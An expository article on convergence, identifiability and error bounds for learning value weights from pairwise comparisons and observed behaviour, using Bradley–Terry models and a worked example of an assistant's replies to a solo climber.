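# Convergence and stability guarantees for learning value weights from feedback

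## Weights, feedback and three things a guarantee can be about

A machine learning system that learns value weights from feedback scores each option on several considerations, and works out from people's answers or choices how much each one should count. The considerations may be ethical, such as harm avoided or fairness, or aspects of quality, such as the accuracy of a summary. People weigh these considerations differently. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a donor kidney. Participants wanted to favour patients who would gain most from the transplant and patients on whom many other people depend, but some worried that counting dependants at all would be unfair.

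Mathematicians can prove a good deal about this kind of learning. But a proof that the weights "converge" shows that they converge to something in particular, which could be any of at least three things.

### The weighted score

Write a for an option and φ(a) for the list of its scores, one per consideration. The weight vector w holds one number per consideration, and the option's total is the weighted sum

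w·φ(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + w_dφ_d(a).

Suppose a healthy adult asks an AI assistant for help planning a solo winter climb. The assistant has three candidate replies and scores each from 0 to 1 on harm avoided and on autonomy respected. The evaluator, the person who gives the feedback, has weights (3, 1), so a point of harm avoided counts three times as much as a point of autonomy.

| Reply | Harm avoided | Autonomy respected | Total with weights (3, 1) |
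|---|---|---|---|
| A: advises against the climb, gives only a guide's number | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| B: gives the route with warnings and a turn-back time | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| C: gives the route as asked, without comment | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A weighted sum cannot express every view about trade-offs. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) names two limits. The first concerns balanced options. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Some people would want the balanced one, but no pair of positive weights selects it, because if w₁ is the larger weight, the option (1, 0) scores w₁ and the balanced option scores at most 0.9w₁. The second limit concerns strict priority, such as the view that no gain in autonomy can justify any loss in harm avoided. With a weight of 3 on harm avoided and 1 on autonomy, a gain of more than 0.3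 in autonomy outweighs a loss of 0.1 in harm avoided. Raising the 3 to 300 only increases the gain needed to more than 30.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses a more general score, (Σ αᵢrᵢᵖ)^(1/p) with p at most 1, where the αᵢ are the weights and the rᵢ the scores. At p = 1 it is the weighted sum. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the option's worst score, and in that limit the balanced option wins, 0.45 against 0. The weighted sum is still popular because it is simple to compute with and a person can read the weights.

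The mathematics is also easier if the scores φ(a) are known and fixed, leaving only w to learn. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) make this assumption in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In their setting, φ is usually a language model with its last layer removed, so the coordinates of φ have no names like "harm avoided", but the algebra is the same.

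### Forms of feedback and the Bradley–Terry model

Feedback comes in several forms. In a comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two options or ranks a longer list. In a rating, the evaluator gives one option a number. The simplest model treats that number as the total w·φ(a) plus random error, so learning the weights becomes ordinary linear regression. In a correction, the evaluator changes what the system produced, for example by editing a reply or pushing a robot's arm onto another path. A learner can treat this as a comparison in which the evaluator preferred the corrected version to the original. The system can also infer what people care about by watching their choices, without asking them anything, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew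 and colleagues (2026) regard this last form as risky for learning values, because weights inferred from good behaviour may identify the best conduct but score everything else wrongly.

Xiong and Singh ask people which consideration two replies differ on most, which is a less common question. They assume that people tend to name the one for which the difference multiplied by the consideration's weight is largest.

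None of these answers reveals w by itself. The learner needs a feedback model, an assumed rule by which a person's weights produce the answers the system sees. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(evaluator prefers a to b) = σ(w·φ(a) − w·φ(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near one. In the example, reply A scores 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3 higher than reply B, so the evaluator prefers A to B with probability σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57. B scores 0.7 higher than C, which gives a probability of about 0.67 that the evaluator prefers B. A scores 1.0 higher than C, which gives a probability of about 0.73 for A. An evaluator who fits this model therefore chooses the lower-scoring reply quite often when the totals are close, so a different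 choice at a second sitting is not evidence against the model.

The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights make the evaluator's answers more consistent. With weights (6, 2) the order of the replies is the same, but the probability that the evaluator prefers A to C rises to 0.88. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates ratio from size by making the weights sum to one and dividing the score difference by a "temperature". The original evaluator then has weights (0.75, 0.25) and temperature 0.25. The ratio is enough when only the ranking of options matters, so *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) tries to learn only the direction of w.

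Shi and Knox also assume that the answers involve no chance. Each answer cuts the set of possible weights with a straight line, and everything on the wrong side is discarded. If the evaluator prefers A to B, then 0.3w₁ − 0.6w₂ must be at least zero, so the weight on harm avoided must be at least twice the weight on autonomy. But an evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry model with weights (3, 1) gives the opposite answer 43% of the time, and the cut then discards the correct weights.

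The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists. The chance that an option comes first is e raised to its total, divided by the sum of e raised to each option's total. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, assumes that observed choices follow the same rule, which is why Zhu and colleagues could treat comparisons, rankings and observed choices in one framework.

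To fit the weights, the learner looks for the w under which the answers it received were most probable. For comparisons this means minimising the loss

L(w) = −Σ log σ(w·[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]),

summed over all the answers. An answer the model expected adds little to the loss, and a surprising one adds a lot.

### Systems that learn weights

Shen and colleagues apply this to the personalisation of generative models. They start with small expert models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality: 29 for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories. They estimate how much a user cares about each measure from the user's comparisons, using a Bayesian method that starts with equal expected weights and updates them with the Bradley–Terry model. They then blend the experts' parameters in proportion to the estimated weights. After 100 comparisons per user,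 the users preferred the result to an equal blend in 91.7% of decided judgements on radiology summaries, 77.1% on captions and 64.3% on stories. Most of these users were language models playing a persona, and the same model with the same persona description gave the feedback and judged the outcome, so the percentages measure how well the method follows a persona's answers. Minimising the loss without the Bayesian prior often produced outputs the personas liked more, but the weights varied more between samples of feedback.

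*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a related system, PReF, which models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base reward functions, with separate weights for each user.

The system of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sorts the agents in a society into groups and learns one weight vector per group, while learning the scores φ at the same time. This relies on the assumption that members of a society mostly agree about what a value means and disagree about its importance. The researchers tested the system on simulated agents in two small worlds. In one, firefighters trade off professionalism against "proximity", the researchers' name for saving lives regardless of the consequences. In the other, a car trades off reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The learned groups reproduced about 97% of the agents' comparisons in the firefighter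 world and 91% in the car world. Because the researchers chose each agent's weights, they could compare the learned weights with the true ones, which nobody can do for a human being.

Many systems with a weighted score do not learn all their weights this way. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, that re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by 19 basic human values, such as caring and achievement. In one, the weights came from a questionnaire about the participants' values, and in the other, the participants set them with on-screen controls. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the learner uses comparisons from each of several teachers to infer what that teacher wants, but the weights that trade one teacher off against another never come from feedback. A theorem about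 learning from comparisons does not apply to weights of these kinds.

### Three targets

Where a system does learn its weights, its designers may be aiming at any of three things.

The minimiser of the fitting loss is the weight vector that makes L(w) as small as possible on the answers collected. It depends only on the data and the formula for L, and a computer can usually find it to any desired precision. The evaluator's weights are the ones that generate the person's answers, if the feedback model is true of that person. The right weights are the ones that ought to govern the decision, whatever determines which ones those are.

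A small example shows how the three things a guarantee can be about differ. The evaluator with weights (3, 1) answers twenty comparisons. In ten of them, the two replies differ only on harm avoided, by a full point. In the other ten, they differ only on autonomy, also by a full point. The Bradley–Terry model gives a 95% chance of picking the safer reply and a 73% chance of picking the one that respects autonomy more. Suppose the evaluator picks the safer reply nine times out of ten and the more autonomy-respecting one eight times out of ten. These counts have probabilities of 31% and 27%, so neither is unusual.

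Because each comparison involves one consideration, the loss splits into two parts. The part for harm avoided is −9 log σ(w₁) − log(1 − σ(w₁)), and it is smallest where σ(w₁) equals the observed share, 0.9. That happens at w₁ = ln 9 ≈ 2.197. By the same reasoning w₂ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Now suppose, purely for the sake of the example, that for an adult who risks only his own neck the right weights are (1, 2). The climber's three replies then come out like this:

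| Weights | A | B | C | Reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss minimiser (2.197, 1.386) | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.05 | B |
| Evaluator's weights (3, 1) | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.90 | A |
| Right weights (1, 2) | 1.30 | 2.20 | 2.30 | C |

The fitting procedure did its job perfectly, and it chose a reply that neither the evaluator's weights nor the right weights would choose.

More answers would help with one of the two gaps. As they accumulate, the shares settle at 95.3% and 73.1%, and the fitted weights settle at 3 and 1, provided the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the fit settles on the pseudo-true weights, the best fit available within the wrong model. Shen and colleagues prove under technical conditions that their estimate approaches the minimiser of the expected loss. They identify that minimiser with the user's weights only under a separate assumption that the user follows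 the model. When they checked their uncertainty ranges, intervals meant to contain a true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. But that check used answers generated from the method's own model and prior, so it could not have detected a wrong model.

More answers cannot close the gap to (1, 2), because the evaluator's clicks carry information about the evaluator. If the evaluator is too protective of climbers, a better estimate will reproduce that fault more accurately. Some definitions of alignment exclude this problem. Shi and Knox, for example, call a reward function "human-aligned" when it agrees with a given preference ordering, which makes alignment a matter of the evaluator's preferences by definition. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gives a reason for caution about relying on preferences in this way. Participants who saw the same kidney-allocation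 comparison several times did not always choose the same patient, and according to the paper, a tool built on such answers may depart from people's moral values. There is also no agreement on what makes weights right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) starts from the lack of any consensus on the correct ethical theory, and in its system a designer or a survey sets the degree of belief in each theory.

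### What a theorem may claim

Theorems about learned weights claim different things, and the names for them are easy to confuse:

- Identifiability means that unlimited feedback would leave only one weight vector possible, up to differences that do not matter.
- Convergence means that the learned weights come as close as one likes to a stated target, and stay there, as answers or update steps accumulate.
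- Low regret means that the system loses little value, by a stated standard, through the choices it makes instead of the best ones.
- Bounded drift means that there is a limit on how far the weights can move, in one step, over a whole run, or away from a moving target.
- Robustness means that a stated amount of bad feedback can do only a limited amount of damage.
- Correctness means that the weights reached are the right weights, or lead to right decisions.

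An optimisation guarantee is a proof that a procedure reaches, or stays near, the solution of its own stated mathematical problem. A correctness guarantee is a proof that the learned weights are the right ones. A proof that the procedure recovers the evaluator's weights requires an optimisation guarantee and a true feedback model. It is a correctness guarantee only if the evaluator's weights are also the right ones.

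Regret depends on the weights used to measure it. The assistant that uses the fitted weights shows the climber reply B, which loses 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3 by the evaluator's weights and 2.3 − 2.2 = 0.1 by the right weights. An assistant that had learned (3, 1) exactly would show reply A, which loses nothing by the evaluator's weights but 1.0 by the right ones. Zhu and colleagues measure regret, which they call sub-optimality, by the reward that generates the human answers, so the second assistant would have zero regret by their measure.

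## Which weights the feedback can determine

Unlimited feedback can determine the evaluator's weights only if no other weights would produce the same answers equally often. Given a feedback model and a set of questions, each weight vector gives every possible answer a probability. The weights are identifiable if any two weight vectors that give all the answers the same probabilities differ only in ways that do not matter for the intended use. For example, a system that only ranks options can ignore the overall size of the weights.

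A proof of fast convergence doesn't help if the weights aren't identifiable from the feedback. If every possible answer has the same probability under one weight vector as under another, the two have equal fitting loss, whatever the evaluator answers. Which one the fitting program returns then depends on something unrelated to the evaluator, such as where the search started.

### What comparisons leave open

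The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two totals, so adding 10 to the total of every option does not change any answer. Likewise, if all the replies that people compare are equally polite, the weight on politeness adds the same amount to each total, so the comparisons cannot determine that weight.

Comparisons also do not determine the overall scale of the weights unless the noise level is fixed. With a temperature T, the probability of preferring a to b is σ((w·φ(a) − w·φ(b))/T), so weights (3, 1) at temperature 1 and weights (6, 2) at temperature 2 give identical probabilities. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which fixes the scale by assumption. If the evaluator's true temperature is 2, the fitted weights will be half their true size, but their ratio will be correct. The scale matters when a system adds up several people's weights. Someone with fitted weights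 (6, 2) may care twice as much as someone with (3, 1), or may only answer more consistently, and comparisons alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Some noise in the answers is useful. Suppose an evaluator never errs and prefers climbing reply A to B and B to C. Any positive weights with w₁ at least twice w₂ fit these answers, however often the system repeats the questions. An evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry model with weights (3, 1) prefers A to B 57% of the time and B to C 67% of the time. Those shares correspond to score differences of 0.3 and 0.7, which gives two equations:

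0.3w₁ − 0.6w₂ = 0.3 and 0.3w₁ − 0.2w₂ = 0.7.

The only solution is (3, 1).

### The covariance matrix and its null directions

For larger sets of comparisons, a matrix shows what the answers can determine. Write x = φ(a) − φ(b) for the list of differences between the two options in a comparison. For n comparisons, Zhu and colleagues define the data covariance matrix as

Σ = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ).

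With two considerations, this is a 2 × 2 table. The diagonal holds the average squared difference on each consideration, and the other two entries each hold the average product of the two differences.

For any direction v in weight space, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·x)² over all the comparisons. If this average is zero, v·x is zero in every comparison, so changing the weights from w to w + tv changes no probability, however large t is. Such a v is a null direction of Σ. If the average is positive, v·x is nonzero in at least one comparison, and moving the weights along v changes the answer probabilities in that comparison because the logistic function is strictly increasing. So under the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed temperature, the comparisons identify the weights if and only if Σ is invertible, meaning it has no null direction. Error bounds that measure distance with Σ do not limit the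 error along a null direction.

Suppose harm avoided and autonomy always rise together in the queries, as they might if every comparison sets a good reply against a careless one. In half the comparisons the better reply leads by 0.4 on both considerations, and in the other half by 0.2 on both. Every entry of Σ is then (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.1, and (1, −1) is a null direction. The better reply wins with probability σ(0.4(w₁ + w₂)) or σ(0.2(w₁ + w₂)), so the answers determine the sum of the weights and nothing else. For an evaluator with weights (3, 1), the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.69. They are the same for (2, 2) and (1, 3), but these weights disagree about the climber:

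| Weights | A | B | C | Reply chosen | Chance of preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 | A | 0.73 |
| (2, 2) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | B | 0.40 |
| (1, 3) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | C | 0.14 |

The last column shows that asking the evaluator to compare replies A and C separates the candidates, because A is 0.6 better on harm avoided and 0.8 worse on autonomy. If the evaluator prefers A 73% of the time in the long run, then 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂ = 1. Since w₁ + w₂ = 4 as well, the only solution is (3, 1).

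Zhu and colleagues point out that a system can look for such queries automatically by choosing the pair of options whose difference the past comparisons cover worst. This is the pair with the largest value of xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse defined. With λ = 0.01, the value is about 1.5 for another query of the old kind, with a lead of 0.4 on both considerations. It is about 12.5 for B against C, about 41 for A against B and about 98 for A against C, so the system would ask about A and C.

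A null direction is harmless if the options the system later chooses between do not differ along it either. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with scores (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the first weight, but the choice between them does not depend on it. The first weight would matter if a third action scored 0 on the first consideration.

### Separate items and normalisation

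Some systems learn a separate score for each item instead of weights on shared considerations. The same algebra applies if φ(a) has a 1 in the position for item a and 0 elsewhere, so that w is the list of item scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no comparison, so (1, 1, …, 1) is always a null direction.

There is no other null direction if comparisons link every item to every other, directly or through other items. If people have compared only item 1 with item 2 and item 3 with item 4, the scores (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 11, 10) fit equally well. Repeated comparisons between an item from one pair and an item from the other would determine how far apart the two pairs' scores are.

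Researchers remove a harmless ambiguity by normalising, which means adding a rule that picks one weight vector from each set of equivalent ones. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero. This suits separate items, because subtracting the average score from every item's score changes no comparison. It does not suit weights on considerations, because it would exclude the evaluator's weights (3, 1), which sum to 4. In the example where harm avoided and autonomy always rise together, it would fix only the sum of the weights, which the answers already determine. Shen and colleagues require the weights to sum to one and leave the temperature free. This removes only the scale, as long as the original weights have a positive sum.

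### Comparisons of behaviour over time

Adding a constant to every score is harmless when the system makes a single choice, but it can reverse the goal in a task with several steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies people's preferences between short segments of behaviour, such as a few moves by a delivery vehicle. The usual feedback model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each segment's partial return, the sum of its rewards. A vehicle that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination does best by taking the shortest route. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. This change raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the model predicts the same preferences between them. In experiments on tasks of this kind,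 the partial return model performed very poorly without a correction for this problem.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible segments are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Besides the problem with constants, they found two other ways partial return can fail this test.

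Feedback can fail to determine the weights when the answers contain no noise. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. An error-free evaluator who compares outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to safety and safety to losing. With Bradley–Terry noise, the answers differ slightly. The evaluator would prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 answers when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. So weights can be identifiable in theory even when nobody could collect enough answers to find them.

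Partial return can also fail because of the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If every segment is one step long, the answers contain no information about the discount factor, even though changing it can change which policy is best.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge segments by regret, meaning how far each action in the segment falls short of the best available one. They prove that this model is identifiable, with or without noise. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so the evaluator ranks these highest, and the ranking shows which actions are best in each situation. This is enough to recover the best policies, but not necessarily the weights that explain them. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it, which is a strong assumption wherever the evaluator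 knows less than the system. When Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, the regret model predicted them better than partial return did.

### Inference from behaviour

A learner can also infer weights by watching what people do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same policy, since a learner cannot tell them apart even with unlimited observation. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions in a group lead to the same result in that use.

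A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. Skalse and Abate prove that such a person's behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, gives every situation a number and adds to each step's reward the discounted number of the next situation minus the number of the current one. Over a whole course of action, the numbers in between cancel. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Neither change matters while the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order.

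A perfectly rational person reveals less than one who makes mistakes, because mistakes show how much worse the other options are, just as the noise in the climber's replies did. If a perfectly rational person sometimes takes each of the best actions and never any other, a learner can recover the best policies, but usually not how the others rank.

These results cover every possible reward function. If the learner knows the considerations but not their weights, potential shaping makes the weights ambiguous only when some weighted combination of the considerations is itself a shaping term. Suppose all of a climber's routes end at the same hut, and one consideration scores each step by how much closer it brings him to the hut. Without discounting, the total on this consideration is the same for every route, so the learner cannot infer its weight from his choices. As long as he is heading for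 that hut, the weight also makes no difference to which route is best.

The ambiguity matters when the system uses the learned rewards in a different setting. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chances. Rewards of 1,000 for X and −990 for Y average 5. So do rewards of −990 for X and 1,000 for Y, so under both reward functions the action is better than a certain reward of 4. If the chance of X rises to 51%, the averages become 24.9 and −14.9, and the action is better than the certain reward under the first function but worse under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard models of behaviour, any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can have this effect. So can any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. Reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can then differ by as much as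 the researchers' distance measure allows.

This is a worst case, and it depends on allowing rewards as extreme as 1,000 and −990. A fixed list of considerations with limits on their weights would exclude many such rewards. Watching people in more than one environment also helps. In the example, the person's behaviour at a 51% chance of X would distinguish the two reward functions. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for one common model of behaviour.

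### When the person's rationality is unknown

All these results assume a known link between what people value and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a learner could infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The learner knows the person's policy π for every situation and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

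Any reward function is compatible with the policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Suppose someone always chooses reply A for the climber. This person may have weights (3, 1) and pick the highest total. But someone with weights (−3, −1), under which the replies score −2.9, −2.6 and −1.9, would also choose A if they always picked the lowest total. The Bradley–Terry model excludes the negative weights only because it assumes that people are more likely to choose an option with a higher total. More observation cannot help, since the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose.

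The usual remedy for this sort of problem is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they argue that the remedy fails here.

Some explanations of a policy π are simple but useless. One pairs a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. A few extra instructions can turn any explanation that fits into one of these, by running its planner on its reward function to get π and then building the useless explanation from π. So the useless explanations are never much longer than the shortest one that fits.

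Reversing the signs also adds little complexity. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so does the opposite reward function with a planner that reverses its input before using it. A search for the lowest value takes about as many instructions as a search for the highest. Simplicity is therefore not a dependable reason to prefer a person's values to their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity would favour a wrong explanation over the true one requires the true planner and reward function to be much longer than the shortest alternative. They conjecture that this is the case, and point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers seemed to affect what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found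 a simple rule for separating values from errors despite a very long search.

This is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on how the true explanation compares with the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and the behaviour is intricate too. If people's actions come from something like values and planning, the shortest program may well contain both, and the true explanation would then be among the shortest. This objection leaves the point about reversed signs intact, because that point does not depend on the conjecture.

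The choice of programming language also matters, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They consider only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take few instructions, and this restriction seems fair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not single out the true explanation either, because a planner that always returns π runs about as fast as π itself.

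Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends mostly on the premise that the planner could be anything at all, which is also the easiest premise to give up. They hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate prove a result of this kind for a person who takes every action with some positive probability and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will then find a reward function with the correct optimal policies, even if the person's errors follow some other pattern. But assuming that the person takes the best actions most often excludes the systematic biases that worry Armstrong and Mindermann, where the usual action is the wrong one.

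Combining several kinds of feedback also narrows the possibilities. When harm avoided and autonomy always rise together by equal amounts, comparisons determine only the sum of the weights. Xiong and Singh's question, which asks people to name the consideration on which two replies differ most, would also show which weight is larger. But each kind of feedback needs its own assumption about how answers relate to values. Even a person's statement that they care about safety is behaviour that a planner with reversed signs could produce.

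Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he is playing confidently. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards.

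Even a bias that is easy to measure needs an assumption of this sort. Suppose the evaluator with weights (3, 1) also favours whichever reply comes first on the screen, adding 0.5 to its total. The evaluator then prefers A to C 82% of the time when A comes first and 62% of the time when it comes second. These rates correspond to score differences of 1.5 and 0.5, so the learner can work out that A leads by 1.0 on its merits and that position is worth 0.5. But an evaluator who valued being listed first, with a weight of 0.5, would give the same answers. Most people would call this preference for the first reply a bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can agree on such judgements only because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A learning system will treat the 0.5 as an error only if its designers build in that assumption.

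## Convergence with more feedback and with more update steps

Learned weights can converge in two senses. As people give more answers, the weights ŵ that minimise the fitting loss approach the evaluator's weights w*, provided the evaluator follows the feedback model. As a computer takes more update steps on a fixed set of answers, its weights after t steps, w_t, approach ŵ.

In the example with twenty comparisons, w* is (3, 1) and ŵ is about (2.197, 1.386), so the distance between them is about 0.89. A better algorithm cannot shorten that distance, and more answers don't help if the algorithm stops long before it reaches ŵ.

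### More answers

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between ŵ and w*. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

The left side measures the error using the covariance matrix Σ of the comparisons. When λ = 0, it equals √(vᵀΣv), where v = ŵ − w*. This is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences for those comparisons. In the example it is 0.63, because the predictions are off by 0.80 on ten comparisons and by 0.39 on the other ten.

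On the right side, n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of considerations, and δ is the risk that the bound fails. B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Zhu and colleagues give no value for C, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how many comparisons are enough. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. At δ = 0.05, going from 2 considerations to 20 takes 4.6 times as many for the same error.

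The remaining symbol, γ, has the largest effect. The lemma gives it as

γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

where L is a limit on the length of an option's list of scores. At LB = 1, γ is about 0.197, and at LB = 5 it is about 0.0066. Since the bound contains γ²n, it requires roughly 875 times as many comparisons in the second case.

This formula seems to contain an error. Two lists of length L can differ by as much as 2L, so score differences can reach 2LB, which is the value the lemma's proof uses. With 2LB, γ is 0.105 at LB = 1 and 0.000045 at LB = 5, and the factor of 875 becomes about 5.3 million. The printed formula is correct if L instead limits the length of the difference between two options.

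The proof shows why γ matters so much. If w* were exactly the minimiser, the loss would be flat there. Chance variation in the answers gives it a slope at w*, but the slope shrinks like √(d/n) as answers accumulate. The loss also curves upwards around w*. If ŵ were far from w*, the curvature would outweigh the slope and the loss would be higher at ŵ than at w*, which is impossible because ŵ minimises the loss. So the distance between ŵ and w* is at most about the slope divided by the curvature.

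Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability of the answer. The contribution is 0.25 when the evaluator is equally likely to choose either option, but only 0.0066 when one option leads by 5 and the evaluator chooses it 99.3% of the time. γ is the smallest contribution that the limits on scores and weights allow.

The bound treats every comparison as this uninformative, so it can be very pessimistic. Zhu and colleagues also show that for large n the error is approximately normal, with a spread that depends on the actual probabilities. In the example, the standard error of a weight is 1/√(k·p(1 − p)), where k is the number of comparisons on that consideration. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,200 comparisons on harm avoided and about 510 on autonomy. The larger weight makes the answers more predictable, so it takes more comparisons to estimate, but only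 about four times as many.

The lemma assumes the Bradley–Terry model at temperature 1, known scores, a w* that lies within the limit B, and independent answers. It also treats the questions as fixed. A system can still choose each question by how poorly the earlier questions cover it, because that rule doesn't depend on the answers. A system that chose questions based on earlier answers would need a different proof.

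If Σ has no null direction, the bound also holds with λ = 0. Otherwise λ must be positive, and the bound limits the error along a null direction only to some multiple of B, no matter how many answers there are.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, learned from rankings of several replies, which its developers split into pairs. The bound for this method has the same form as the bound for single comparisons. The bound for fitting whole rankings of K replies at once has an extra factor of K⁴ (256 for four replies) in front of d + log(1/δ). But Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose analysis and show that fitting whole rankings gives the smaller error when n is large, so comparing the two upper bounds doesn't show which method learns faster.

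Answers without noise can speed up learning. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that sees pairs of numbers from a distribution with an unknown mean and is told which number in each pair is more probable. In a normal distribution, the more probable number is the one closer to the mean, so each answer shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. After n pairs, the gap between the nearest midpoints on either side of the mean shrinks like 1/n, while the error of a plain average shrinks like 1/√n. With a standard deviation of 1, the gap averages about 0.035 after 100 pairs and 0.00035 after 10,000, while the standard error of the plain average is 0.071 after 100 pairs and 0.0071 after 10,000.

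Shi and Knox's straight cuts rely on the same principle. But the rate does not carry over directly to value weights, because it depends on assumptions that Jourdan and colleagues describe as restrictive, and their learner receives the numbers themselves as well as the comparisons. They also point out that minimising the logistic loss may not lead to the true parameter when the answers contain no noise.

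### When the system must also estimate the scores

Xiong and Singh drop the assumption that the scores are known. Their system learns the score on each consideration from comparisons on that consideration alone, and learns the weights from people's reports of which consideration shows the greatest difference. In their model, the probability that a person names consideration i is proportional to exp(αᵢ·|difference in score on i|), where the weights αᵢ sum to one.

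The resulting policy provably approaches the best one at a rate of about 1/√T over T rounds. The gap is the distance between the policy's average scores and a target set, which contains the combinations of scores that people would accept. The theorem therefore bounds the loss from the system's choices but does not separately bound the error in the weights. When the system combines the shortfalls of several groups into one measure, the rate becomes T^(−1/(2q)), where a larger q gives more emphasis to the least satisfied group. At q = 2, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds.

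The proof assumes that replies from the best policy and from the original model differ by some minimum amount, on average, on every consideration. Without such differences, people's reports would contain little information about some of the weights. The model of these reports also has no temperature, which matters because its weights must sum to one. Suppose people follow the same formula with weights (3, 1), and the system asks them only about climbing replies A and C. They name harm avoided 73% of the time. The model can predict at most 65%, so the estimate settles at (1, 0), the weights that give this maximum.

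Sometimes the scores depend on things the system cannot observe, such as a user's goals. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a system that infers probabilities for these hidden facts from its observations and a learned model of how the facts change. The system then computes the scores from these probabilities.

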